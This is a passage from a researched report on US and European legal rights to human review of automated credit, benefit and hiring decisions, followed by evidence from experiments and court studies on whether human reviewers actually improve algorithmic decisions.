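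If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets her see the report and dispute it. The Act now generally entitles her to the score the bank used and the main factors behind it. If she disputes the report, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Bureaus send most disputes to the original lender through an automated system that reduces the complaint to a short code, so she cannot count on anyone reading her explanation closely.

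Neither Act requires a person to make the decision or reconsider it. The nearest thing to a hearing is a provision of Regulation B that requires a lender that considers credit history to also consider, if the applicant asks, any information suggesting that the history is misleading. If the van owner missed some payments while she was nursing her father, she could make the bank consider the reason even though the record was correct. The provision covers only credit history, not income, and does not require a human to consider the information.

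### Benefits and federal agencies

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which covers the matching of government databases, is stricter about evidence. Suppose a match shows a benefit claimant's name on a bank account holding $20,000. The account may belong to her elderly mother, with the claimant named on it only to pay the bills. Before stopping her payments, the agency must confirm the amount, whether she could actually use the money, and when she had it. She then usually has 30 days to contest the findings, unless the benefit programme sets its own period.

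An agency can skip the independent check if the match shows only someone's identity and the federal benefits she receives, and the agency's data board is highly confident in the information. Even when the agency must check, the Act governs the evidence, not who examines it, so a second computer record might be enough. The Act also covers only certain comparisons between databases, so a risk score that an agency calculates from its own files would usually fall outside it.

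The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum is the main White House guidance on agencies' use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, train the staff who use them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular use, and the memorandum gives claimants no right to sue.

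The Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed giving people more choice. They should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a person instead, where appropriate, as well as appeal afterwards. The blueprint was not binding, but in 2024 the administration told agencies to offer such an opt-out where practicable. The 2025 memorandum kept the appeal but dropped the opt-out, so a claimant who wants a person must now wait until an automated decision has gone against her.

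### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI in important decisions, but it never came into force. Companies complained about its cost, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the new Act removes the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements to run risk-management programmes, assess systems' impact and report to the attorney general. People keep rights to information, correction and, in some cases, human review. Colorado has therefore given up most of the supervision that could help people who never complain, and now relies mainly on rights that individuals must exercise themselves.

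The Act applies when automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Unlike Article 22, the Act can therefore apply when a person makes the final decision. The van owner could use it even if the loan officer had studied her case, as long as the score contributed to the refusal.

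It is hard to prove that a score influenced someone's judgment, so the attorney general has proposed a presumption. His first draft of the rules, published on 11 August 2026, offered two versions. In a revised draft of 6 October, he chose the second, which Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged would be easier for companies to satisfy. Under the revised draft, a score is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence such as a record of independent review.

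The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, which gives companies less reason to employ reviewers. Independent agreement would indeed trigger the presumption, and the SCHUFA test has the same problem. But it still makes sense to ask the bank for the evidence, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

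Companies can also rebut the presumption by showing that they consistently applied a hard cut-off. This is reasonable for a grant programme with an income limit, where the software only compares two numbers. But if the final rules let a bank treat a minimum credit score as such a cut-off, some of the most mechanical refusals could fall outside the Act.

#### What the bank must tell her

The bank must tell applicants before it uses a covered system, but a prominent notice or link is enough. If the decision goes against the van owner, the bank has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it, explain her rights, and tell her how to learn more about the system and the sources of its data.

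The Act does not expressly require companies to give reasons, but the attorney general's draft rules would. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies to give the principal reasons specifically, disclose any score they relied on, and identify inferences they drew about the person. A company that could not explain how its system had influenced a decision would break the rules. Companies could still withhold trade secrets if they said they were doing so.

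A lender can meet Colorado's notice requirement with the notice it sends under federal credit law, as long as that notice also contains the information Colorado requires. The lender must still offer correction and human review.

The van owner can have false or materially inaccurate facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Under the October draft she could at least see her score. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only the kinds of data behind a score, arguing that applicants might use scores to work out how a model detects fraud. The draft also requires companies to name every source of their data, which the Chamber says they cannot do. That objection is stronger for data that has passed through several brokers than for data the company bought directly.

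#### Who reviews the refusal

After a refusal, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review", which the Act defines much more fully than Article 22 defines human intervention. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the system's purpose, limits and main factors, and not "default to the system output". The ten-second clerk meets almost none of these requirements. The August draft also implies that companies must accept new information from anyone who requests a review, so the van owner could explain her bad year.

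However, a company only has to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank with loan officers could hardly say that reviewing the refusal of a $15,000 loan was unreasonable, but a shop that offers instalment plans on $200 purchases might. This wording favours companies that have already replaced their staff with software, as does the strict reading of "necessary" in Article 22. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft reverses the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. An applicant facing homelessness would then have a much stronger claim to review than someone refused a store card.

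Crenshaw argues that the draft rules on review go beyond the Act, which he says requires only a trained person with the power to override the decision. His account omits the duties to consider evidence and not to default to the algorithm's output, which exclude a clerk with little training.

#### Who is left out, and who can enforce the Act

Several groups get little from the Act. It treats insurers as complying if they are subject to the state's insurance law on algorithms, and it exempts most health providers and health insurers except when they make employment decisions. It also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, and its employment rules cover only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. Either of these last two limits would probably exclude an Uber driver whom software suspended for suspected fraud.

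Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a refused applicant cannot sue under it. Under the federal credit statutes, she can sue a lender that withholds its reasons or a credit bureau that fails to investigate her dispute. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must usually give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The compliance firm GLACIS (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming it would need four-tenths of an extra employee.

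EPIC says that it and two other advocacy groups told the attorney general in October that his draft rules were a positive step but left companies ways to evade responsibility. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups instead warned of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare. The Chamber asked for at least a year after the final rules. The complaint about time is fair, because the attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January, the day the Act takes effect. He has offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

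#### The xAI lawsuit

It is uncertain when Colorado's attorney general will be able to enforce even those. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act, arguing that it violated freedom of speech and equal protection. The attorney general agreed to a pause, and the court ordered him not to act on violations of the Act, or of any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that violations during the pause are protected too, and that xAI had to file its request by 11 June at the latest.

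Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the suit was continuing and enforcement remained suspended, but the article wrongly attributes several of the old Act's duties to the new one, so it is weak evidence. The legislature has repealed the discrimination provisions at the centre of the suit, and EPIC thinks some or all of the claims may now be moot. The suspension matters more to the van owner than the constitutional argument, because if it is still in force in January, she will have a right to review that nobody can enforce.

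### California's opt-out

California's rules come from its privacy regulator and apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act. The act covers businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado has no such thresholds.

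California's rules also cover fewer decisions than Colorado's. A system counts as ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the regulator removed this after businesses objected. The adopted test is close to the European one. A bank can avoid the rules by having the loan officer consider the case properly, but not by employing the ten-second clerk.

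A covered business must tell people in advance how the system works, what part any human plays and how the business will decide about those who opt out. After a decision, people can ask how the system processed their data, what output it produced and how the business used that output.

California's main new right is to opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for significant decisions. But a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Most banks will probably prefer appeals, because fewer people will use them. So in practice the opt-out may mostly become human review after the decision.

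A further exception covers hiring and admissions. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the system only to assess applicants' ability to perform, and if the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

### The van loan under three laws

California's ADMT rules name credit as one of their subjects, but they don't cover many ordinary loans. The state's privacy act exempts data that lenders handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and much of what lenders do with credit reports. That federal law protects people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes, so someone refused a loan for a family car may get little from California's rules. The van owner is borrowing for her business, so she may be able to use the rules for the information on her form.

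Colorado's Act, by contrast, probably covers a business borrower. It first defines a "consumer" as someone acting in a personal or household capacity, which does not obviously include her, but it extends the term to anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado a company evaluates. The Act also covers data that California exempts, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out.

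| | Colorado | California | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone refuses her | Covered | Covered, apart from exempt data | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Clerk confirms the score in ten seconds | Covered | Covered, apart from exempt data | Same as score alone |
| Officer weighs the score with her account | Covered if the score affected the outcome | Not covered | Not covered |
| Access to a person | Review after refusal, if commercially reasonable | Opt-out, or a human appeal instead | Human intervention under the contract and consent exceptions |
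| Special treatment of credit | Federal notice can replace the state notice, but review still applies | Most personal loans and credit reports exempt | None |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Privacy regulator and attorney general | Regulators and the applicant herself |

### The federal attempt to displace state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from the bill. Polis had supported the moratorium, and 40 state attorneys general had opposed it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block those laws. In spring 2026 the administration moved to join xAI's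 case against Colorado.

*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a further federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. As of October there was still no federal AI statute, according to Mills. The administration objects mainly to rules that it thinks make AI systems distort their results to avoid discrimination. Rules requiring notices and human review do not do that, so they are less likely to be challenged in court, although a general moratorium could eliminate them too.

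Lenders could also make an older argument, that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act blocks Colorado's extra disclosures. The Act bars states from regulating some subjects it already covers, including certain duties of companies that refuse people because of a credit report. Lenders would have more trouble using this argument against human review, which the Act does not mention.

### Has the United States moved towards Europe?

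From January, if enforcement goes ahead, people in Colorado will have a formal right to ask a private company to have a person reconsider a refusal, without first showing that their data were wrong. No general federal statute gives them this right. It also extends to decisions in which a human already took part, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

The reasons behind these laws are still mostly American. Colorado put its Act in its consumer protection code, treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, and limits human review to what is commercially reasonable. California's exception for hiring shows this more clearly. An employer need not offer an opt-out if its software works and does not unlawfully discriminate, which makes sense if human involvement is meant to prevent bad results. Article 22 has no such exception.

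Colorado's right to review fits this explanation less well. A bank cannot avoid review by proving that its model is more accurate than its officers, and an applicant can request it even if her refusal was correct. Someone who accepts Waldron's argument for hearings could use it to defend this right, though the Act never mentions dignity and pairs review with correcting errors.

Europe is also moving towards the American position. Britain now generally lets software decide first and a person reconsider on request, and the proposed change to Article 22 would allow the same for many contracts in the EU. A refused borrower in Denver, London or Paris may soon have similar legal rights. The larger difference will be in enforcement. The Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million after drivers complained, while applicants in Colorado must rely on an attorney general whose budget covers less than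 half an extra employee.

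## Do people correct a machine's errors in experiments?

Rights to human review make decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a bank's scoring system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 of them right. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 40% of the 100 errors, or 40 decisions, but she also wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, or 45. The bank ends up with 895 correct decisions, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

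This reviewer is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But the system makes nine correct decisions for every error, so despite her skill she overturns slightly more correct decisions than wrong ones.

### The break-even condition

Call the system's accuracy *a*, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches *c*, and the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses *f*. Accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review helps only if the errors she fixes, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the correct decisions she spoils, *af*. That gives the condition

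*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

In words, the catch rate divided by the false-reversal rate must exceed the system's correct decisions divided by its errors, which is harder to achieve when the system is more accurate.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Ratio the reviewer must beat | Accuracy after review at 40% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 84% |
| 90% | 9 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 99 | about 94.5% |

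If the system is right 99% of the time, even a reviewer who corrects every error lowers overall accuracy if she wrongly reverses more than about 1% of the correct decisions.

A clerk who approves every decision after ten seconds leaves accuracy unchanged. A reviewer who overturns decisions at random lowers accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time. Article 22 and the Colorado Act both rule out the clerk's kind of review, but a reviewer can satisfy either law and still make the decisions less accurate than the clerk would.

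The condition gives all mistakes equal weight, but some may be worse than others. Suppose the reviewer sees only refusals, nine in ten of them correct, and that refusing a sound borrower is twice as bad as lending to someone who will default. The ratio she must beat then falls from 9 to 4.5, so the same reviewer does more good than harm.

The effect of review also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of the wrongly refused ask for review but only a tenth of the others do. The reviewer sees 50 wrong refusals and 90 right ones. To break even, she needs to overturn wrong refusals at only 1.8 times the rate at which she overturns right ones. She would correct 20 wrong refusals and mistakenly overturn four or five right ones. Review on request can therefore improve accuracy where checking every case would reduce it, provided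 that people with good grounds are more likely to ask for review.

### What moves the two rates

A reviewer with automation bias may follow a system's advice too readily or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) draws on earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on such advice, while accountability to others for their decisions made them rely on it less. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should take.

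Automation bias makes reviewers correct fewer of a system's errors and overturn fewer of its correct decisions, because they defer to it. Aversion to the system increases both rates. Telling a bank's staff to trust the software less may therefore achieve little, since they could catch more errors but overturn more correct decisions in the same proportion. To raise the first rate relative to the second, they have to get better at telling good advice from bad.

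Fear of blame pushes reviewers toward refusal. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*, a decision-maker's mistakes become visible only after a lenient choice. If an officer overrides the score and the van owner defaults, the bank will know, but if he upholds a wrongful refusal, nobody will learn that she would have repaid. An officer who worries about his record will catch few wrongful refusals and may reverse some sound approvals.

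Reviewers may also accept a machine's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. They would then catch a larger share of the errors against some groups than against others, so a reviewer could improve accuracy overall while leaving most errors against one minority uncorrected.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped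 ethnic minority. This was true whether they were told the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that this had put officials on their guard. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The comparison with an expert would also miss excessive deference to algorithms if people deferred just as much to experts.

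### Estimating risk with a score in view

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) gave two prediction tasks to online workers in the United States. In one, 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others saw an algorithm's prediction in one of five formats.

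Green and Chen scored each estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 by squaring its distance from the outcome and subtracting the result from 1. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.75. In the pretrial task, the participants averaged 0.768 and the algorithm 0.803. About 32% of the defendants in the sample later missed court or were arrested, so a person who answered "30%" for every defendant, without reading anything, would have averaged about 0.78, which is higher than the participants' average.

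In four of the five formats, participants who saw the algorithm's prediction made better estimates than those who worked alone. But they were poorly equipped to correct the algorithm. They could not accurately judge its performance or their own, and they did not rely on it more when its predictions were better. In the pretrial task, they also used its advice in racially biased ways.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found the same pattern across earlier research: advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but they typically misjudge when to depart from it. That research includes Green and Chen's experiments, so the review does not independently confirm them. In a separate online experiment by Biermann and colleagues (2022), cited in Walter's (2023) policy brief on the AI Act, participants also could not identify and improve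 incorrect recommendations.

### Combining a hundred experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

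People with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 on average and by 0.27 when the task was to choose between set options. The first comparison is useful to a bank that wants to help its loan officers, who will probably improve if they see a score. If the bank already lets the score decide and is thinking of adding an officer, the useful comparison is with the score alone.

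When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same procedure for different tasks:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
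| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the break-even ratio was about 2.7 in each. With the birds, people must have fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures, and more if they spoiled any correct answers. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled four more correct answers per hundred than they fixed wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Most people can see that a picture doesn't look like a sparrow, but a well-written fake review has few signs that it is fake. Predicting whether a stranger will repay a loan is probably more like judging the reviews.

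Machines have improved a great deal since 2023, which should make cases like the hotel reviews more common. The findings suggest that as systems improve, adding a person is more likely to lose some of the improvement. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), which relies on this meta-analysis to argue that the phrase "human in the loop" gives false assurance, goes further and infers that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That does not follow, because the loss is relative to the AI alone. A person with a better system may still decide more accurately than the same person with a worse one.

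The meta-analysis also includes only tasks that a person and an AI can each perform alone, and it measures only the outcomes the experimenters chose, usually accuracy. These limits matter for law. For example, a reviewer who made slightly more mistakes but spread them more fairly would count as making performance worse.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a large experiment on whether overseers stop discrimination. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes. They also played a lending game in which they received a loan of 100 points, turned it into 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models on the results. A "generic"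 version used the applicants' gender and nationality along with other facts, and a "fair" version left those two out.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Their pay depended on how the people they chose had performed. A third had no AI. The others saw grades from one of the two versions. The researchers told them which version it was and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

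The warning had no visible effect. The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the grades most strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time.

| Average result | No AI | With generic AI | Following generic AI's advice | With fair AI | Following fair AI's advice |
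|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid per loan | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Sums completed by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as random picks, and the advice barely helped them. The table probably overstates the AI's accuracy, though. The researchers trained the models on the same applicants the professionals later judged and did not test the models on a separate group, so the advice might have been less accurate for new applicants.

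The professionals ignored much of the useful advice, but the generic AI still influenced their choices. It graded Germans above Italians, and professionals who used it were less likely to choose Italians. The shift was largest among the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when working alone. The German professionals already preferred Germans, and the fair AI did not remove that preference.

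Professionals without AI favoured women over men with similar profiles, and this difference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI gave men higher grades. The conference version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), reports that the generic AI led to discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the 2025 report instead describes less discrimination against men overall, but says that male professionals clearly shifted against women.

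Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They also believed that the professionals followed the generic AI more when it matched their own preferences. Their evidence for this is weak, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

Professionals who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. If reviewers know so little about their own habits, a bank cannot use its staff's own accounts to prove to a court that their involvement was meaningful and not rubber-stamping. Records of what they looked at and when they disagreed with the AI would be better evidence.

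A University of Washington experiment, also from 2025, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The researchers imitated the recommendations of language models, which they had previously tested for racial bias. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled their race. The experiment involved 528 people, according to OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*. Without AI, or with neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, participants favoured that race too, up to 90% of the time.

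Differences in the applicant pools help explain why this result differed from the European one. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, so they had reasons of their own to disagree with the advice. In Washington the qualified candidates were equally good, so reviewers had little besides the recommendation to help them choose. Reviewers may be most open to biased advice in such close cases, where each decision is easy to defend and the bias is visible only across many decisions. It would be easier to find by auditing all the decisions than by reviewing them one at a time.

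### Explanations, practice and deciding first

Many proposals for better oversight rely on explaining the system's advice. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The European professionals also saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and still gained almost nothing from the advice. Such an explanation shows the reviewer how the system reached the score, but she also needs to know whether the score is wrong in this case. The explanation may be more useful to the van owner, who can spot a false fact about her own life.

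Practice has not helped much either. Green and Chen told one group the true outcome after every prediction, which is far quicker feedback than a judge or loan officer gets. Of the groups with access to the algorithm, only this one did no better than people working alone. One possible reason is that single outcomes are misleading. If the algorithm gives a borrower a 20% risk of default and she defaults, the estimate may still have been right, but a participant who sees the default may trust the algorithm less next time. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, likewise reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

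These exercises were short, so months of proper training might still help. Training aimed at a particular bias has had some success. In the Washington experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious racial associations made choices that were 13% less biased, which is useful but small compared with the effect of the advice itself.

Reviewers have done best when they decide before seeing the algorithm's advice. Green and Chen asked one group to make an estimate alone, then showed them the algorithm's prediction and let them revise. This group did best in both the pretrial and the loan task. The method makes the reviewer study the case before she knows the algorithm's number, and it leaves a record of what she thought, which would help a regulator see whether her review ever changes anything. It takes more time because she has to work through every case herself. Even this group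 did not learn to rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate, so the method improved their estimates without making them good judges of the algorithm.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead, so that people and AI each do only the part they are better at. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those, the two together did slightly better than people or AI alone, but with so few experiments the gain could be due to chance. A bank could let software predict repayment from the accounts while an officer finds out what the accounts do not show, such as why the van owner's income fell.

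### What a laboratory task leaves out

In most of these experiments, the reviewer had no important information that the machine lacked. Green and Chen's participants saw the facts that the algorithm had used, plus the defendant's race and gender in the pretrial task. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their models to facts that the professionals could also see. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the best reason for having a loan officer, who can ask questions that are not on the form. In follow-up interviews, some of the European professionals said that their contribution was assessing a person's particular situation. The experiment gave them no chance to do this, so it did not test their claim.

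Experiments also need tasks with answers that researchers can check. They can more easily check whether a borrower repaid than whether a welfare office should have excused a late form. Green and Chen could use only defendants whom courts had released and loans that a lender had granted, because nobody knows how the others would have turned out. Their participants estimated risks and did not have to decide how much risk justifies jail.

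The incentives also differ. An online worker who makes a mistake loses a few cents of bonus, while an officer may have a manager who dislikes overrides. Professional experience alone does not seem to solve the problem, since the European professionals, most with at least three years in their field, chose no better than chance. But they were judging strangers' arithmetic and generosity in a game, which banks and employers had not trained them to do.

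How often a system is wrong also affects whether people catch its errors. Experimenters usually make sure that their systems are wrong often enough to measure how people respond, as with the AI that misjudged 27% of hotel reviews. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases may go all morning without seeing an error. Her attention could drift, and she would get little practice at recognising errors.

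*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies trials partly by whether they tracked how an algorithm's effect changes as the same people use it repeatedly, because an hour-long experiment cannot measure that change.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied eight tutors at a German university who spent three months reading a language-model assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students and giving feedback on its answers. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. The researchers redesigned the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to read and share examples with colleagues. The tutors liked both changes but still doubted that their work mattered. The university used their feedback to update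 the assistant only once, a problem that a better interface cannot fix. The study was not designed to measure how many errors the tutors caught, and eight people are too few to generalise from.

Users often notice when a chatbot gets a fact wrong, and the Parliament Magazine article counts this as a success for human oversight. But users cannot count the errors they miss, so their experience is weak evidence of what share they catch. A language model can also produce a fluent argument for its recommendation, whereas most of these experiments used simple scores and grades. The argument might expose a weak recommendation or make it more convincing, and these two effects would move a reviewer's two rates in opposite directions.

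Finally, these are mostly experiments on human oversight, whereas human review usually starts with a complaint, and the person who complains can tell the reviewer where to look. Neither Green and Chen's participants nor the European professionals heard from the people they were judging. If the van owner points out that her score counts a year spent caring for her father as a year of failing trade, the officer doesn't have to find the error alone.

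## What has human review done in systems actually used?

Unlike the reviewers in most of those experiments, judges, social workers and benefits staff often have information that the software lacks, because they can read a file, listen to a phone call or ask a question. Field studies can show whether they use this information well, but nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, or how a visit would have affected a child whom no one visited. Each study therefore needs a comparison to estimate the missing outcome. Researchers have found good comparisons for oversight before a decision takes effect, but few for review after a complaint.

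### Judges who may depart from a risk score

In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies by their risk of reoffending and recommending that low scorers stay out of prison and jail. Judges could ignore the advice. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were much the same apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The advice therefore influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the people it would have kept out of prison.

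Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Overall incarceration stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Age partly explains this. Young people reoffend more often, so they received high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following every recommendation would have incarcerated fewer people overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

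Whether the judges were wrong to depart from the advice depends on what sentencing is for. A study that measured only reoffending would count leniency to a 19-year-old as an error, although many people think someone that young deserves less blame. Racial disparities grew in the courts that relied most on the scores, which is harder to defend. This happened partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

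Kentucky bail judges already had risk scores when the state began recommending, in June 2011, that they set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the advice did not change. The recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so they can't have learned much from the advice. Albright attributes the increase to the protection the recommendation gave judges from blame if a released defendant went on to offend.

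The protection helped some defendants more than others. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resist risk scores, Kentucky judges rejected lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the advice more often, which widened the gap.

The most direct test of whether judges' departures improve accuracy comes from a large mid-Atlantic city. Bail judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so they had less room than Virginia's judges to pursue other aims. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look inaccurate merely because she was lenient. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, for example, the algorithm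 would release the 70 with the lowest scores.

The comparison requires knowing how the defendants a judge jailed would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges, which is reasonable because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

Judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it would have released and 54% of those it would have detained, according to NBER's research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other tenth of judges did better than the algorithm, but they were only about six people, based on the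 sample of 62 judges reported in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

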